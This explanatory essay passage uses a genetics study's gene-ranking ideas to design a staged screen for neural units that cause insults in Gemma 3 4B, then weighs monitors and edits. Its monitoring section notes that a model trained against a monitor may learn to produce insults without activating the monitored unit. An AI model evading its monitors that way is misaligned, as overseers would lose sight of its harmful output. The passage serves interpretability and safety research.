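Even two kinds of association study can rank genes differently. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, compared genome scans with burden tests for 209 traits. A burden test pools all the rare mutations that disable a gene and checks whether people who carry one differ in the trait. The burden tests found 1,852 associations between a gene and a trait, but only 480 (26%) fell in the top regions of the corresponding genome scan.

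For height, the gene NPR2 ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the scan. The region around another gene, HHIP, ranked third in the scan, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but HHIP had essentially no signal in the burden test. Both genes have a plausible role in growth.

Spence and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing a gene's importance for a trait from its specificity. Let γ_1 be the effect of disabling the gene on the trait under study and γ_t its effect on trait t. Importance is γ_1², and specificity is

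γ_1² / (γ_1² + γ_2² + γ_3² + …)

where the sum covers all traits that affect survival and reproduction. The strength of the signal in a burden test is proportional to γ_1² × p(1 − p), where p is how common the disabling mutations are. Natural selection keeps mutations rare if they do a lot of damage, so p(1 − p) is roughly proportional to the gene's length divided by that same sum. The signal is then proportional to length times specificity.

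Suppose disabling one gene has a squared effect of 4 on height and a total of 5 across all traits, while disabling a second gene has a squared effect of 9 on height and a total of 90. The second gene is more than twice as important for height. But the first has a specificity of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the second, so its expected signal is eight times as strong if the genes are equally long. If the second gene is eight times as long, the expected signals are equal.

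Genome scans favour specific variants for the same reason. But a variant can be specific even if its gene is not, for example if it alters the gene's activity only in growing bone. Spence and colleagues suggest that this is why scans find genes with many roles, which burden tests tend to miss. Chance also affects the strength of a variant's signal, because the signal depends on the variant's frequency, which drifts over the generations. With equal effects, a variant at 50% frequency gives a signal about five times as strong as one at 5%.

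A unit's score depends partly on how often the unit is active. Suppose a unit is active only on texts with one particular kind of insult, which make up 5% of the toxic texts and none of the clean ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, even if the model could not produce that kind of insult without it.

### A staged design for units

A researcher could adapt the geneticists' approach to find the units that cause insults in Gemma 3 4B. Computing the behaviour measure M, the score for an insult minus the score for a polite alternative, takes one forward pass per prompt. Ablating each of the 348,160 units on 500 prompts would take about 174 million passes, or 20 days at 100 passes a second. Ablating only a shortlist of 1,000 units would take 500,000 passes, or 83 minutes.

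The researcher first scores every unit on how well it signals the behaviour across a set of texts. This takes little compute because one pass records all the activations. The texts should come in pairs that differ only in the behaviour, and the model should have written at least some of them. The researcher then rescores the highest-scoring units on new texts and keeps, say, 800.

The next step is to group units that are close substitutes. The stored activations are enough for this, but the researcher should calculate correlations within the toxic texts and within the clean texts. Across both sets together, two units that each have a Cohen's d of 4 would have a correlation of 0.8 even if they had nothing in common except the label. (With equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, the correlation due to the label alone is d² / (d² + 4).)

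Gradient attribution then estimates each unit's effect. It takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, and a backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes. The same passes give estimates for every unit in the model, so the researcher can add 200 units with ordinary scores and high attribution to the shortlist. Unit B, with its AUROC of 0.58, could be one of them. The sign of the attribution also shows which groups to split, since the effects of a unit that promotes insults and one that suppresses them could cancel out if both are ablated together.

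The researcher first ablates all 1,000 shortlisted units together, setting each to its average on matched clean prompts, to test whether they affect the behaviour, and then ablates one group at a time. If ablating the whole shortlist changes the behaviour but ablating each group alone does not, the remaining groups may be compensating for the ablated one. Ablating all the groups except one would show whether that group can sustain the behaviour by itself.

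If a group has an effect, the researcher tests each of its units on new prompts, first by ablating that unit alone and then by ablating the rest of the group while leaving that unit working. The second test is for cases like P and Q, which each seem to do nothing when ablated alone.

The surviving units then need matched random controls. If they lower M by more than all of 99 random sets, the p-value is 0.01.

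The costs might look like this, if the 1,000 units form 200 groups of five and 30 groups have an effect:

| Step | Forward passes, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Score all units on 2,500 texts | 2,500 |
| Rescore on 2,500 new texts | 2,500 |
| Attribution on 500 prompts | 1,500 |
| Ablate the whole shortlist, then 200 groups | 100,500 |
| Retest 30 groups and test their 150 members in two ways | 165,000 |
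| Ablate 99 random sets | 49,500 |
| Total | 321,500 |

The total is less than 0.2% of the cost of ablating every unit.

Finally, the researcher has to check what else the units do. A group with a large effect on insults might have equally large effects on refusals, factual accuracy and grammar, which would make it important but not specific. Measuring all of these for 30 groups is feasible. Letting the edited model write freely takes more compute, since every token needs its own step. The toxicity test that Suau and colleagues used has 125,000 continuations, so at 20 tokens each it would take 2.5 million steps for a single edited model. It therefore makes sense to run this test only on the last one or two candidates. The test is still worth running because M covers only the choice between two tokens.

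### Estimating what the screen missed

Any screen misses the causes that it ranks low. A ranking by AUROC misses causal units that are active only on rare kinds of insult, and those that are equally active on all texts. Attribution recovers some of these, but it also misses some causes.

A quick check is to fix the 150 confirmed units at their clean averages and see how much of the behaviour is left. Suppose M is normally 4 points higher on prompts that lead to insults than on matched clean ones, and fixing the units reduces the gap to 2.4. The other units can still produce 60% of the difference. The check takes only 500 passes on each kind of prompt, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 60% comes from a few strong causes or many weak ones. Some of it may also arise because later layers compensate for the fixed units.

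Testing a random sample of the units that the screen rejected gives a more detailed answer. Suppose the researcher draws 2,000 of the remaining 347,160 units, ablates each on 500 prompts, and finds that six lower M by at least 0.05. Scaling up gives

6 / 2,000 × 347,160 ≈ 1,040

missed causes of that size. If all 150 confirmed units also pass the 0.05 mark, the screen found 150 of about 1,190, or 13%. With only six hits the estimate is rough. The 95% interval runs from about 380 to 2,270 missed causes, so the screen found somewhere between 6% and 28%. Had none of the 2,000 units passed, there could still be about 520 missed causes.

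The six units need retesting on new prompts before anyone scales up their count. If one harmless unit in 1,000 passes the threshold by luck, about two of the six are false positives, and the scaled-up count would include nearly 350 false positives.

The sample takes a million passes, three times as many as the rest of the design, and finds very few of the missing units because each has only a 0.6% chance of being drawn. Sampling more heavily where causes are likely finds more of them with the same number of passes. For example, the researcher could test 1,000 units from the 10,000 rejected units with the highest attribution, and 1,000 from the other 337,160. If 40 units in the first sample pass and one in the second does, the researcher has found 41 causes instead of six, and the estimated total is 400 + 337 = 737. But nearly half of that estimate depends on a single unit, so the total is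 still very uncertain.

Ablating units one at a time also misses redundant causes and the many units whose effects fall below 0.05, so the result is best read as an estimate of how many strong, non-redundant causes the screen missed. Ablating random sets of several thousand rejected units would give some idea of the weak and redundant ones.

### Monitoring and editing

A developer who only wants to detect insults can stop after the second step. A monitor needs to work well on the texts it will be used on, and an AUROC can overstate how well it will do so. Unit A has an AUROC of 0.92. If its activations are normally distributed and the alarm threshold is set so that 1% of clean replies trigger it, it catches 37% of the toxic ones. If one reply in 1,000 is toxic, then among 100,000 replies the monitor would catch 37 of the 100 toxic ones and raise 999 false alarms. The developer could combine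 several units or send flagged replies to a slower and more accurate check, neither of which requires knowing whether the units cause the behaviour.

Units that cause a behaviour don't necessarily make better monitors, as the example of the neurons for copying an address showed. But a monitor can lose its accuracy when the model changes. If developers train a model to avoid replies that trigger the monitor, it may learn to write insults without activating unit A.

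To justify an edit, a developer needs evidence from the later steps that it reduces the behaviour in text the model writes, does so more than the same edit to random units, and does little damage elsewhere. The developer doesn't need to show that the units are the only cause, or to test each unit if editing the whole group has the right effect. Individual tests are necessary when someone wants to call a particular unit a toxicity neuron or to edit as few units as possible.

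The units with the largest effects may not be the best ones to edit, a point Spence and colleagues make about drug targets. Evidence from burden tests predicts success in drug trials better than evidence from genome scans does, and they suggest this may be because drugs aimed at trait-specific genes have fewer side effects. Unit B would be worth damping if it mainly promotes insults. If the model also relies on it to write dialogue, a weaker but more specific unit could be the better target.
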